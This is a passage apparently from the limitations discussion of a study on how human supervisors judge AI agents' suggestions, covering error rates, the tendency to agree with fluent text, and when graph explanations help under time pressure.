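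The advice tasks also made errors easier to look for, because people had to judge every suggestion and between a quarter and a third of the suggestions were wrong. Neither is true for someone monitoring a reliable robot. The results should therefore apply best to a supervisor who approves an agent's proposals one at a time without hurry, such as someone checking a travel booking before the agent pays for it. A supervisor watching a robot move through a burning building could plausibly also tend to agree with fluent text, and shorter deadlines might well make this worse. A graph is much less likely to help that supervisor, because on the hard puzzles people had to work through its boxes and lines to benefit from it.
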